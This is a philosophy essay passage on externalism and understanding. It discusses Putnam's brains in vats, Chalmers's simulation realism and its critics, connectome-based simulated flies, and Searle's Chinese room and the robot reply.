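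Another possibility is that the brains' word "tree" refers to nothing. Putnam allows for this with the qualification "if we mean anything at all". Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited* (2022), take it seriously because Putnam said almost nothing about which causal links are sufficient for reference. A word does not always refer to what regularly causes its use. Whenever you see a tree and say "tree", impulses in your optic nerve help cause the remark, but your word refers to the tree, not the impulses. The trees in the image may be a better candidate, since the brains seem to see and talk about them, but it is unclear what sort of thing a tree in the image is.

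### Understanding as an ability

Putnam also concluded that understanding is an ability to use words and images in the right circumstances. He denied that it consists of having images, words or feelings in the mind, since someone who does not understand can have all of these. A man might have any number of mental images of trees and still not know what to do when asked to point to a tree, even with trees all around him. He might even picture what he was supposed to do without knowing that he was supposed to do it. The ability he lacks is close to what Marconi called referential competence.

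If another brain asked a vat brain to point to a tree, it would send out the signals that normally raise an arm, and the computer would give it the experience of its arm rising towards the tree. It could tell what it calls oaks from what it calls pines, and correct itself after mistaking one for the other. It could draw every inference we can draw about trees. If "tree" refers to something in the image or the program, the brain has both inferential and referential competence with its word. By Putnam's own standard, it understands the word, although it means something different by it than we do.

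The brain cannot do anything with real trees, but someone might say that it lacks only the opportunity. A pilot trained entirely in a simulator may be able to fly a real aeroplane, and a vat brain that acquired a body and woke up in a wood would probably say "tree" when it saw an oak and walk around it. So the brain seems to have the internal part of our skill. But the simulator's designers copied a real aeroplane and told the pilot what the training was for, whereas the vat has no designers. If Putnam is right, the brain's word "tree" was not about oaks before it woke up, so calling the oak a "tree" would be a mistake in its own language, although a useful one. Twin Oscar would make the same kind of mistake if he landed on Earth and called our lakes "water".

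The vat case is therefore more like Twin Earth than like a room full of machinery that understands nothing. An ordinary person and a vat brain could be alike inside and both understand "tree", but understand different things by it. The difference affects nearly every word for objects outside the mind, so it is much wider than the difference between the twins, which was limited to a liquid. In the same chapter, Putnam denied that a machine limited to typed conversation could refer to anything, but he did not say that about the brains.

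The verdict is less clear if the brain's word "tree" refers to nothing. The brain would still respond skilfully to the shared hallucination, but there would be no objects for its skill to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* says that, on Putnam's view, a speaker can be minimally competent with a word even if every sentence she accepts that contains it is false, but she must have some idea of what thoughts she can use it to express. A brain whose word expressed no thought could not meet that condition, however skilfully it responded. Someone who thinks understanding is purely a skill might still say that the brain understood.

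### Is the causal premise justified?

Ludwig accepts that Putnam's conclusion follows from the causal premise but denies that the thought experiments support that premise. Part of the objection concerns the word "refer". Suppose you say "The bald man in the corner is a spy" when the corner is empty. You have not referred to anyone, but your sentence means what it would have meant if a bald man had been standing there. Ludwig suggests that the brains may likewise mean by "tree" exactly what we mean, in which case most of their beliefs about their surroundings would be false because there were no trees.

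You can describe an imaginary man in a corner because you have met men, corners and bald heads. The brains have met nothing of the kind, so the example does not show that a thought can be about trees without any contact with the things in its description, though the spilled paint does not show that this is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that anyone who accepts a standard form of externalism is already committed to the causal premise, so support for that premise might come from Twin Earth and the arthritis case instead. Internalists who reject those arguments could reasonably side with Ludwig.

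Ludwig also objects that Putnam treats mental images too much like physical pictures. We can describe a line in the sand by its shape, without mentioning what it represents, but it is much less obvious that we can describe a mental image this way. Putnam himself has to describe the image on the treeless planet as being like an image of a tree. Ludwig holds that we know what we are thinking through the conscious character of our thoughts. If a vat brain's thoughts had the same conscious character as ours but a different content, neither of us could know from that character what we were thinking. If the conscious character also differs, Putnam's examples no longer describe two people whose minds seem the same to them but who think about different things.

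A possible reply is that you can know what you are thinking without being able to tell it apart from every alternative. Thorpe and Wright give the example of a witness who got a good look at a robber and could recognise him in the street, but might fail to pick him out of a row of lookalikes. Wright adds that when surroundings change the content of a thought, they also change the content of the thinker's beliefs about that thought. When a vat brain thinks "I am thinking about a tree", "tree" means the same thing as it does in the thought being described, so the brain is right about its own mind. This reply answers the dilemma only if knowledge of one's own thoughts can consist in being reliably right about them. Ludwig wants that knowledge to rest on something the thinker is conscious of.

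The remaining complaint is that the causal premise does not remove the magic from reference. Ludwig says that causal theories never explain why a causal relation should make one thing be about another. A footprint has a cause, but it is not a thought about a foot. *External Reference and Residual Magic* argues instead that Putnam did not go far enough. His strong notion of reference tacitly depends on the internalist assumptions he rejected, it claims, and should be replaced by a more modest one. Neither criticism proves that the brains can think about trees, but both suggest that Putnam was more successful at ruling out accounts of reference than at giving one of his own.

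### What the brains cannot think

Putnam used the story to argue that we are not brains in a vat ourselves. In Wright's version, slightly shortened, the proof runs as follows:

1. In my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
2. In the language of the vat brains, it does not.
3. So my language is not theirs.
4. If I were a brain in a vat, my language would be theirs.
5. So I am not a brain in a vat.

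The opening premise relies on the fact that people can say what one of their own meaningful words refers to by using the word again, as in "'snow' refers to snow". Wright thinks the proof is sound. A brain in a vat could use the same words and perhaps prove something true, but it could not have the thought that we express with the conclusion.

Whether the proof could persuade someone who was unsure if they were a brain in a vat depends on how much such brains understand. Thorpe and Wright consider the case where the brains cannot have definite thoughts. Someone who thought they might be one would then have to doubt whether "brain in a vat" meant anything when they used it, so they could not simply assume the proof's first premise. If the brains can have definite thoughts, but about different things from ours, the doubter can still trust that the phrase means something and say what it refers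 to. Even then, Thorpe and Wright conclude only that the charge that the proof begs the question is "not proven".

Wright's main reservation is that a mind could have mostly true beliefs and still lack the concepts it would need to describe its own situation. If "tree" refers to a feature of a program, the brains refer to that feature without thinking of it as part of a program, much as Oscar in 1750 referred to H₂O without thinking of it as H₂O. Chemists later found out what water was, but Wright thinks the brains' way of interacting with their world prevents them from ever forming the concepts they need. They could learn a great deal about how their trees behave, yet never be able to think that they were brains or that a machine was feeding them signals.

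They might still come close to it in very general terms. Thorpe and Wright observe that causal contact is an implausible requirement for many of our concepts, and that a few abstract ones, such as those of logic, thought, reference and importance, are enough to describe this general sort of predicament. If the brains have those concepts, one of them could correctly suspect that some fact was enormously important to it and that it had no means of thinking about that fact.

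## An emulated brain living in a simulated world

Putnam imagined living brains in a vat. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the whole of Earth, starting long before anyone now alive was born, and that the simulation includes a man, Sim Oscar, who shares Oscar's causal topology. His brain is an emulated brain, a computer process that reproduces a brain's causal topology in fine detail. Every signal it has received came from the simulated world. He has felt simulated rain since childhood, and he learned the word "rain" from simulated parents. He never lived on Earth, so his words can't refer back to anything he encountered there.

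Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, uses the term "pure sim" for a creature whose brain is part of the simulation it lives in. A biosim is a living creature connected to a simulation from outside, like the people in the film *The Matrix*. Hardly anyone doubts that a biosim has a mind, so the dispute is about what its thoughts refer to. People can also doubt whether a pure sim has thoughts at all.

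The two cases also differ physically. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, mentions hot showers and skateboard crashes as experiences that are hard to simulate. Chalmers interprets the worry this way: a living brain might have to warm up or be jolted, not just receive the right nerve signals. In a pure sim, where the brain is simulated too, the programmers can simulate the warm brain along with the shower.

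Programmers could also run the mind and the world under separate rules, as in some artificial-life programs. Scientists in such a world would find no physical basis for their thoughts, and would correctly conclude that their minds lay outside the physical world they could observe. Sim Oscar's brain, by contrast, obeys the same simulated physics as his umbrella, so a simulated surgeon could open his skull and find it.

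### Chalmers's argument for true beliefs

*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003), an essay for the film's official website, argues that someone who has spent a whole life in a simulation has mostly true beliefs about the world around them. Most people would say instead that Sim Oscar is badly deceived, because he thinks he is standing in the rain when there is only a computer in a dry room.

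Chalmers argues that living in a simulation would mean that there is a level of computation beneath electrons and quarks, and that beings outside our space and time created the universe. If physicists discovered such a level, they would not conclude that there were no electrons or chairs, just as chemists didn't stop believing in water when they found that it consisted of molecules. Many religious people already believe that such beings created the universe, and they don't infer that they have no hands. For a biosim, but not a pure sim, Chalmers adds that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it, as Descartes thought. So if you learned that you had always lived in a simulation, you should change your mind about what rain ultimately consists of, but not about whether it rained yesterday.

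An obvious objection is that a computation beneath physics would produce real physical processes, whereas a simulation produces only simulated ones. Chalmers answers with two principles:

- Any abstract computation that could simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physical processes.
- If a computation could underlie physical processes, the way something carries it out makes no difference to whether it does.

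The argument for the principle about simulation is that a full simulation of physics needs an element for every particle, and each element must change as its particle does, so the computation has enough causal structure to underlie physical reality. The principle about how the computation runs rests on what we would say if physicists found computation beneath atoms and later learned what was running it. No answer would persuade them that atoms did not exist, even if somebody had built the computation as a simulation.

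The processes that simulate an object must also be causally connected, in the right way, to somebody's experiences of that object. Chalmers says that a simulation with nobody connected to it is simply a simulation. He can therefore agree with Searle about the weather office's rainstorm, which nobody experiences as rain, and still hold that Sim Oscar's beliefs about rain are true.

A biosim easily meets the requirement because its living brain has the experiences, but a pure sim meets it only if its emulated brain has experiences too. Chalmers recognised this in his 2003 essay and took no position there on whether computation is enough for consciousness. So the argument shows at most that if Sim Oscar has a mind, his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true.

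Putnam had suggested that a vat brain's thoughts might be true because they refer to whatever causes them. Chalmers thinks this argument is inconclusive, since "phlogiston" had rich causal connections to burning and still referred to nothing. He instead draws his conclusions about reference from what we should say if we found ourselves in a simulation. The argument is therefore most convincing when we apply it to ourselves. To be persuaded, someone who is sure we are not in a simulation and is looking at Sim Oscar's computer from outside must also accept that what we would say about our own case holds for his.

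How many of Sim Oscar's beliefs are true also depends on how much the programmers simulate. If they model only one city, he may be right that it is raining in his street but wrong that it rained in San Francisco last week. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that many simulations might be small in this way, with travellers vanishing at the edge of the city and returning with false memories. Chalmers replies that detailed memories of San Francisco have to come from somewhere, and that the obvious way to produce them is to simulate San Francisco.

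### Tucson, hair and friends

Chalmers, who was working in Tucson, Arizona, when he wrote the essay, considers a simulated counterpart who thinks "I am in Tucson" while the computer is in New York. He says that the counterpart's word "Tucson" refers to virtual Tucson, a pattern of activity in the computer, rather than to our Tucson, and that the counterpart may well be in virtual Tucson. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, believes that he has hair although his body in the pod is bald. His word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he does have.

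Virtual hair might exist at a higher level than the bits in the computer, just as chairs exist at a higher level than the physics that produces them. It may seem impossible to say exactly which bits are the hair, but Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to say which part of the quantum wavefunction is a chair.

Chalmers thinks that other words, such as "friend", "action", "philosopher", "experience" and "computer", mean the same for someone in a simulation as they do for us. He calls these words semantically neutral, and the test is that Twin Earth stories don't work for them. If neither twin defers to other speakers, both mean the same thing by "friend".

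A neutral word such as "friend" is harder to satisfy than a word such as "hair." Neo's word "hair" refers to whatever plays the part of hair in his surroundings, so virtual hair is enough. But "I have friends" is true of Sim Oscar only if he has friends in our sense, which requires other people with minds. If the programmers filled his city with mindless figures, he would be wrong to think he has friends, though still right to think he has hair.

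An emulated brain could also use neutral words to describe its own situation. Wright feared that brains in a vat could never form the concepts they would need to do this. Chalmers grants that such a brain may be unable to think that it is a brain in a vat, but he argues that it could still think that its mind gets its inputs from a computer simulation of a world, because all the words in that description are neutral.

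Chalmers thinks Oscar and Sim Oscar share a form of narrow content even where their words refer to different things. Roughly, each man's sentence "Water is wet" is true if the watery-looking stuff in his own surroundings is wet.

### The pattern that includes the rain

The causal topology of a brain leaves out the weather, but any system whose parts affect one another has a causal topology. A brain, a raincoat and a cloud affect one another, so together they have one too.

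Write *m* + *w* for a mind *m* together with its world *w*, and *T*(*m* + *w*) for the causal topology of the whole. Let *R* be some relation between a mind and its world. Then *R* depends only on the joint pattern if, for any two such wholes whose minds and worlds correspond:

if *T*(*m* + *w*) = *T*(*m*′ + *w*′), then *m* has *R* to *w* if and only if *m*′ has *R* to *w*′.

Simulating the mind and world together preserves every relation of this kind, but simulating the mind alone may not, because *T*(*m*) = *T*(*m*′) does not constrain *w*′. This follows from the definition, though Chalmers does not state it in this form. He comes close in a note to the 2003 essay, where he writes that virtual germs really do cause virtual disease, because one part of the computer affects another.

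Suppose Oscar hears drumming on the roof, looks out the window, says "It is raining" and picks up his umbrella. The rain caused him to say it, and he would have said something else if the sky had been clear. The umbrella will keep the rain off his coat. He has experienced rain many times before, and he learned the word from people who had experienced it too. These are all causal facts, so each has a matching fact about Sim Oscar and his simulated rain.

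The two men's sentences have different conditions for being true, assuming that Chalmers is right about reference:

- Oscar's "It is raining" is true if and only if drops of H₂O are falling where Oscar is.
- Sim Oscar's "It is raining" is true if and only if the simulated-rain process is going on where Sim Oscar is in the simulated world.

Because the joint patterns match, these conditions hold at corresponding moments for Oscar and Sim Oscar. Their beliefs are therefore true or false together, even though they differ in content. If a neighbour with a garden hose fools Oscar, a simulated neighbour with a simulated hose fools Sim Oscar. The matching patterns may preserve knowledge as well, and Chalmers is inclined to think that people in a lifelong simulation know about as much as we do.

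Chalmers describes a contrasting case, the Chaos Hypothesis, in which a mind receives random signals that happen, by an enormous coincidence, to be just like those from an orderly world. He thinks there would be no external objects for this mind's beliefs to be about. An emulation of Oscar's brain receiving such signals would go through the same internal states as Sim Oscar's.

| What is true of Oscar | Emulated brain, signals that match by chance | Emulated brain in a simulated world |
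|---|---|---|
| He moves from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet" | Yes | Yes |
| He says "It is raining" because of what is falling outside | No | Yes, because of simulated rain |
| His umbrella keeps off what he calls rain | No | Yes |
| His sentence "It is raining" is true | No | Yes, if it is about simulated rain |
| Drops of H₂O touch his skin | No | No |

The table shows that a relation can depend on the surroundings and still survive simulation. An uncle copied without his family is no longer an uncle, but a copy of the whole family keeps the pattern of who is whose brother or child. Wetness is different because it also depends on what the surroundings are made of. So even if understanding is relational, it doesn't follow that Sim Oscar lacks it. One would also have to show that the relation needs something besides the joint pattern, such as real water or real space.

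The match also has to be detailed enough. To save effort, programmers might simulate drops and puddles but no molecules, and invent suitable readings whenever a simulated chemist used an instrument. Sim Oscar could still get wet, in his own sense of the word, and know when to take an umbrella. But his chemists' theory of what rain is made of would be false, because nothing in the computer would correspond to hydrogen or oxygen.

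### Which words really shift?

On the Twin Earth model, our word "rain" applies only to falling H₂O. But astronomers speak of methane rain on Saturn's moon Titan, so the word may cover any liquid that falls in drops from clouds, which would make it less like "water" and more like "friend". In *Skepticism revisited*, Hanley (2016) bases an objection on this kind of uncertainty, accepting that virtual objects are real but asking how far the neutral words extend.

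Hanley suggests that neutral words pick things out by what those things do, while words that shift pick them out by their structure or make-up. If so, there may be many more neutral words than Chalmers's examples suggest. "Desert" and "city" look like good candidates. Suppose Sim Oscar lives in simulated Manchester, his computer stands in real Tucson, and he thinks "I am not in a desert city." If his words mean what ours mean, they apply to Tucson as well as to the cities he knows. His thought then seems true of his location in the simulation but false of his computer's location in the real world. Hanley calls this semantic strangeness.

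An earlier remark by Chalmers provides a partial reply. When a critic says that a brain in a vat is really alone in a dark room, Chalmers answers that the brain is in the room but the person is not. Similarly, Sim Oscar's computer is in Tucson, but he is in simulated Manchester. This defends his beliefs about where he is, but not general beliefs such as "There is no world in which I am connected to a simulation", which Hanley points out would be false.

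One could avoid this conclusion by saying that every word for a kind of thing implicitly includes a requirement about what the thing is made of, so that even Sim Oscar's "city" refers only to cities made of bits. But nobody can rule out from the inside that our own world is also a simulation. Hanley finds that the reply fails in that case, because both worlds would be made of bits and the words would again refer to things in both.

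Hanley aims to revive scepticism about what we know, but the argument also has a consequence for understanding. The more neutral words there are, the more Sim Oscar means what we mean, and the more of his beliefs can be false because of facts about our world. If nearly all his words shift in meaning, he is right about almost everything but seldom thinks about the same things as we do. Either way, Hanley gives no reason to think that Sim Oscar's words are empty.

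### Can anything fall inside a computer?

Even if the word "rain" covers methane, it applies only when something falls, and nothing in the computer moves downwards when a simulated drop falls. Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke both argue, against Chalmers's simulation realism, that this difference matters. Simulation realism is the view that the objects around us would be real if we were in a simulation. Chalmers replies to both in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

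Horgan thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which we then attribute to the things around us. Oscar attributes falling to something that falls. Sim Oscar makes the same attribution, but nothing around him falls, so he is mistaken. Horgan accepts that a word can sometimes refer to whatever plays a certain part in our lives, but he thinks only some things are eligible. For example, the property must belong to objects we perceive, and he denies that anyone in a simulation perceives genuine objects.

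Chalmers argues that we should treat space as we treat colour. Apples look as if a simple, primitive redness covers their surface. Scientists have found no such quality, yet apples are still red, because "red" picks out the physical property that plays the role of redness. Horgan himself says something similar about judgments of colour. Likewise, we seem to experience space as a fixed container that is the same for everyone. According to relativity, no such container exists, but Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If digital properties play the role of space for Sim Oscar, then his word "falling" refers to them.

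The comparison means Horgan has to explain why the standard should be stricter for space than for colour. It is less effective against his claim about perception. Chalmers answers that people in a simulation perceive real digital objects, but this is part of what Horgan denies.

Peacocke asks whether only space could fit the description "the part that space plays". Chalmers describes that part partly by motion, since things change position gradually, and partly by interaction, since nearby things affect each other more. Peacocke imagines a world with two dimensions of space, where sounds can drift up and down in pitch as they move about, and affect one another only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then behaves like a third dimension of space, but Peacocke says it plainly is not one. Adding that space causes spatial experiences would rule out pitch, but Peacocke thinks we cannot say what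 a spatial experience is without mentioning space, so the definition would be circular.

Chalmers replies by asking us to suppose that, in our own world, what we had always experienced as height turned out to be pitch. He thinks we would say that height consists of pitch, not that nothing has any height. He concedes that the answer is less clear if pitch plays no part in experience. As for the circle, he says that we can recognise spatial experiences without first settling what space is, and then ask what causes them.

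Sim Oscar's situation matches the more favourable version of the pitch case, since the digital relations in his computer cause all his experiences of up and down, if he has any experiences. So Peacocke's example does not show that those relations are the wrong sort of thing to be space. But Chalmers's reply again depends on what we would say about ourselves, and Peacocke can insist that a detached observer would describe the case differently.

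Peacocke also argues that seeing a cube can let you know that it is a cube, and that since simulations contain no real cubes, you can infer that you are not in a simulation. Chalmers replies that if you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, then looking at a real zebra does not entitle you to be sure that it is one. This exchange is about whether we can know that we are not like Sim Oscar, and it does not settle what he understands.

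If Horgan or Peacocke is right, Sim Oscar's sentence "It is raining" is false or about nothing, even though the joint pattern is complete. The same would hold for a living brain connected to the same simulation, because the problem is with the simulated rain, not with the person who hears it.

### Does the computer share the brain's pattern?

The argument from the joint pattern assumes that a computer running the right program has the same causal topology as what it simulates, such as a brain. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, denies that this is true of ordinary, general-purpose computers.

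Beisbart agrees that each overall state of the computer corresponds to an overall state of the simulated brain, and that the states follow one another in the right order. But he denies that the computer's parts affect one another as the brain's parts do. A neuron fires because of signals from many other neurons. The number that represents the neuron in the computer may change because a processor followed an instruction stored elsewhere and added the contents of two registers (small stores that hold the numbers in use). Nothing in the brain corresponds to that instruction. The computer may also move the number from one place to another, so no fixed piece of hardware stands for the neuron.

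One could still group the computer's states to match the brain's, but Beisbart thinks the groups would be too artificial to matter. If we look only at natural physical properties, a computer simulating a brain works much like one simulating a galaxy. Beisbart therefore sees no good reason to think simulating a brain in particular would make a computer conscious.

Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar position from biology. He suspects that experience depends partly on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large regions of the brain and affect when individual neurons fire. In his view, a computer that rapidly writes values into memory represents those rhythms but does not contain them. He also doubts that the idea of a perfect duplicate is clear, since replacing a neuron will always shift the timing of something by a millisecond or so.

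Chalmers's reply to Godfrey-Smith also applies to Beisbart's argument. Chalmers says that parts of a computer really affect other parts, so at a certain level of abstraction the dynamics are present, not merely represented. And because brains are noisy, an emulation needs to match their timing only to within that noise. On this view, the processor and its instructions are just a complicated link between the parts that stand for neurons, and causal topology doesn't depend on how links work.

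Whether that description is fair depends on what counts as a part. An ordinary computer has the brain's topology if a part can be whatever is storing a neuron's value at the moment, but not if a part has to be a natural piece of hardware. Engineers could avoid the problem by building a chip with a separate component for each neuron, wired together as the neurons are, and Beisbart allows that such a machine might resemble a brain closely enough. But he points out that the surroundings would still have to run on a general-purpose computer, so Sim Oscar's brain might have the right topology even though the rain in his world didn't. Whether he could refer to such rain is a question that also arises for living brains in simulations, since their signals would come from the same kind of machine.

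### Simulated flies

Researchers have begun to connect models of real nervous systems to simulated bodies, mostly with fruit flies. They work from a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord, has about 20,000. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the fruit fly is the most complex animal whose nervous system and body scientists can currently hope to understand as a whole.

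In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that finds food by taste, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the simulated senses to the brain model and from the brain model to the body. A handful of the model's neurons send commands, such as to turn or to go faster, to separate controllers that move the legs. Engineers had trained these controllers to imitate a walking fly. The brain model has almost no learning or changes of internal state, and the visual signals it receives have little effect on what the fly does.

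Critics questioned how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues made the same sort of simulated fly body walk by connecting it to a model of a worm's nervous system and training an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said that any random network connected in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu of Eon agreed that its fly was not a full copy. A simulated fly can also move well without a connectome. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial networks trained to make one walk and fly.

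In *The cyborg fly* (November 2026), Muñoz Arias tested more directly what the wiring contributes. Muñoz Arias ran the brain and nerve cord of a female fly (155,858 neurons) and a male fly (166,700) in simulated bodies, and compared them with networks whose connections had been shuffled. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend their feeding tube in all five runs. When the program pushed a leg joint, motor neurons resisted the push, though more weakly in the female. A dark disc growing in view produced a takeoff signal in the male but not the female.

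Neither fly could stand or walk on six legs without help from an engineered controller. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly and found that a hand-written rule did the steering when it followed smells, although its wiring had appeared to guide it. The nervous system supplied the rule with a single number.

That finding shows why behaviour alone is poor evidence of a shared joint pattern. Sim Oscar takes his umbrella because signals from the simulated rain pass through his brain and out to his hand. In the rebuilt fly, most of the route from smell to movement bypassed the brain. The flies' brain models are also far from complete. *Connectomes* explains that such simulations copy the wiring and then rely on assumptions about how the neurons behave. None of these flies has lived its life in a simulation, either. Their wiring grew in real flies, and the tests typically last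 seconds. A human brain also has about half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

Living cells have also been given simulated surroundings, in a very small version of the biosim. In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a chip, had improved at the video game Pong within five minutes. Electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular pulse when they hit the ball and random stimulation when they missed. Because the cells are biological, doubts about computer chips do not apply to them, but their simulated world contained only a ball and a paddle.

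## The Chinese room placed inside a robot

Unlike Sim Oscar, who has a complete copy of a human brain but has never encountered real rain, a robot with a camera can record real rain, though its program may work nothing like a brain. Searle discussed such a robot in 1980 because critics had proposed it as an answer to his Chinese room. They reasoned that if a computer fails to understand only because nothing connects its symbols to the things they name, a camera and limbs should solve the problem. Searle argued that adding them would not give the computer any understanding.

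### The room without the robot

Searle's first target in *Minds, brains, and programs* was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say whether he did.

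Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, locked in a room with a stack of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and tells the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that he is receiving stories and questions, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has no idea which character means "hamburger". A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

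The missing ingredient, on his view, is intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out a version of the reasoning that Searle published in 1990. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
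4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

### Adding a camera and limbs

Someone can accept all four lines and still expect a computer to understand, because the words "by itself" leave room for an addition. The robot reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot that can look around, walk, hammer nails and eat. The symbol for hamburgers now turns up because there is a hamburger in front of the camera, and other symbols make the arm reach for it.

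The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with content externalism. The reply's supporters agree with Searle that symbols cut off from the world mean nothing, but think suitable causal connections would give the symbols content. Fodor, Crane, Harnad and the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden and Georges Rey have endorsed some version of the reply.

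Searle answers by changing the story as little as possible:

1. Put the man inside the robot, where he does the computer's work.
2. The camera's signals reach him as further Chinese symbols, and nobody tells him where they come from.
3. The rules, still in English, tell him which symbols to send out. Some of these move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know that either.
4. He does everything the robot's computer would do, and he still understands no Chinese.
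5. So the camera and limbs have added no understanding.

Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that the right program is enough for a mind, whatever it is or isn't connected to. He also points out that anyone who gives the robot reply has abandoned this view. He is right, but that is no objection to people who think understanding depends partly on connections to the world, since they never thought a program was enough.

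### Fodor and the right kind of connection

Fodor's commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do*, appeared alongside Searle's article in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having a brain's beliefs and desires. But he thought Searle had shown only that one kind of causal connection fails, the kind that passes through a man in the robot's head, and that other kinds might still work. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right kind was.

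The same distinction comes up with seeing. You see a tree only if the tree causes your experience. Suppose you lie in a dark room while a surgeon looks at a tree and stimulates your brain to give you a matching experience. The tree is among the causes of your experience, yet you don't see it. Most people would conclude that seeing still requires a causal link to the tree, but that this link is the wrong sort.

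Searle replied with a dilemma about the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung, a kind of omelette. However the symbol is connected to the omelette, the man either learns from the connection what the symbol means or he doesn't. If he doesn't, the connection has added nothing. If he does, he has gained a new mental state, such as an awareness of what causes the symbol, and he interprets the symbol through that state. Searle concluded that a symbol and a cause don't add up to a meaning in either case. He told Fodor that the right kind of connection is any kind that produces intentional content in the agent.

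Fodor didn't claim that the camera teaches the man Chinese, which is the claim the dilemma works against. Externalists don't think a speaker has to know about a causal link for it to help determine reference. Putnam's Oscar referred to H₂O in 1750 without knowing any chemistry, and the listener in Kripke's marketplace refers to Feynman even though he can't trace the chain that leads back to him.

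But Oscar and the listener already had thoughts, and the unnoticed links only helped to determine what some of those thoughts were about. Searle denies that the robot has any thoughts to begin with, so the robot's links would have to produce them. Twin Earth gives no reason to think that unnoticed links could do that. So the robot reply needs a stronger theory than ordinary externalism, one on which causal links can create content as well as select it.

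Fodor spent much of the next two decades looking for such a theory, but by 1991 he had changed his answer to Searle. He now said that the man isn't running the program at all, because when a program is really running, each symbol must cause the next step directly, with nobody in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had met. In 1948 Alan Turing had described a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person could carry out without knowing how to play. Fodor's later view has the awkward consequence that this person wouldn't be running the program either.

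### Why Searle looks inside the brain

Searle's own explanation is that the program lacks the brain's causal powers, which a camera would not supply. He considers it an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.

He illustrates this with a tree. Light from the tree reaches his eyes, neurons fire, and he has a visual experience of a tree. If something else had set off the same firing with no tree there, he would have had exactly the same experience, but it would have been a hallucination. Searle concludes that brain activity determines what the experience represents, while the outside world determines whether that representation is accurate. He draws the same conclusion about a brain in a vat, which could have all the mental states he has now, although most of them would be false.

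Putnam thought that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think about trees. Searle thinks it could, but would usually be mistaken. In a footnote to the 1980 article, he separates two things people expect of understanding, having the right mental states and having states that are true or successful, and says his argument concerns only the first. On his view, cutting a brain off from the world would usually make its mental states false or unsuccessful without changing which states it has.

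In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle applied this internalism to Twin Earth. He suggested that each twin thinks of water as, roughly, whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing this experience. Because "this experience" refers to a different experience for each twin, the same sort of internal content can refer to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Searle can therefore accept that causes outside the head help determine what a word refers to, while denying that they determine its content.

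The hallucination gives his view less support than he suggests. It shows that you can have an experience as of a tree when no tree is present, which externalists accept. People who hallucinate trees have usually seen some before. To support internalism, the example would have to involve someone with no previous contact with trees, and Putnam would deny that this person's experience represented a tree. The claim that brains cause minds doesn't establish internalism either. Striking a match causes a fire, but only where there is oxygen, and a brain may likewise produce thoughts about trees only with the right surroundings or history.

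### What the man's ignorance proves

Suppose the robot walks through a storm. The robot gets wet and the man inside it stays dry. Although the man does all the robot's computing, the fact that he is dry doesn't imply that the robot is. Wetness depends on contact with the rain, and only the robot has that contact. If understanding also depends on a relation to rain, the robot may have that relation while the man lacks it.

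This is a version of what Searle calls the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man, who is only part of it, does not. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that Searle kept missing the point. He wrote that nobody thinks the man gains special new powers by being part of the system, because the powers belong to the system as a whole. Boden thought it was a similar mistake to say that brains understand English, since it is people who understand it.

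The robot makes it easier to tell the two candidates apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might answer that it sees an old friend, but if someone telephones the man and asks him the same question in English, he will complain that he sees the same four walls. Similarly, nobody would charge the man with murder if the robot killed people in Tokyo.

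Searle answered the original systems reply by saying that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), comparing the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but Jekyll does, if Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

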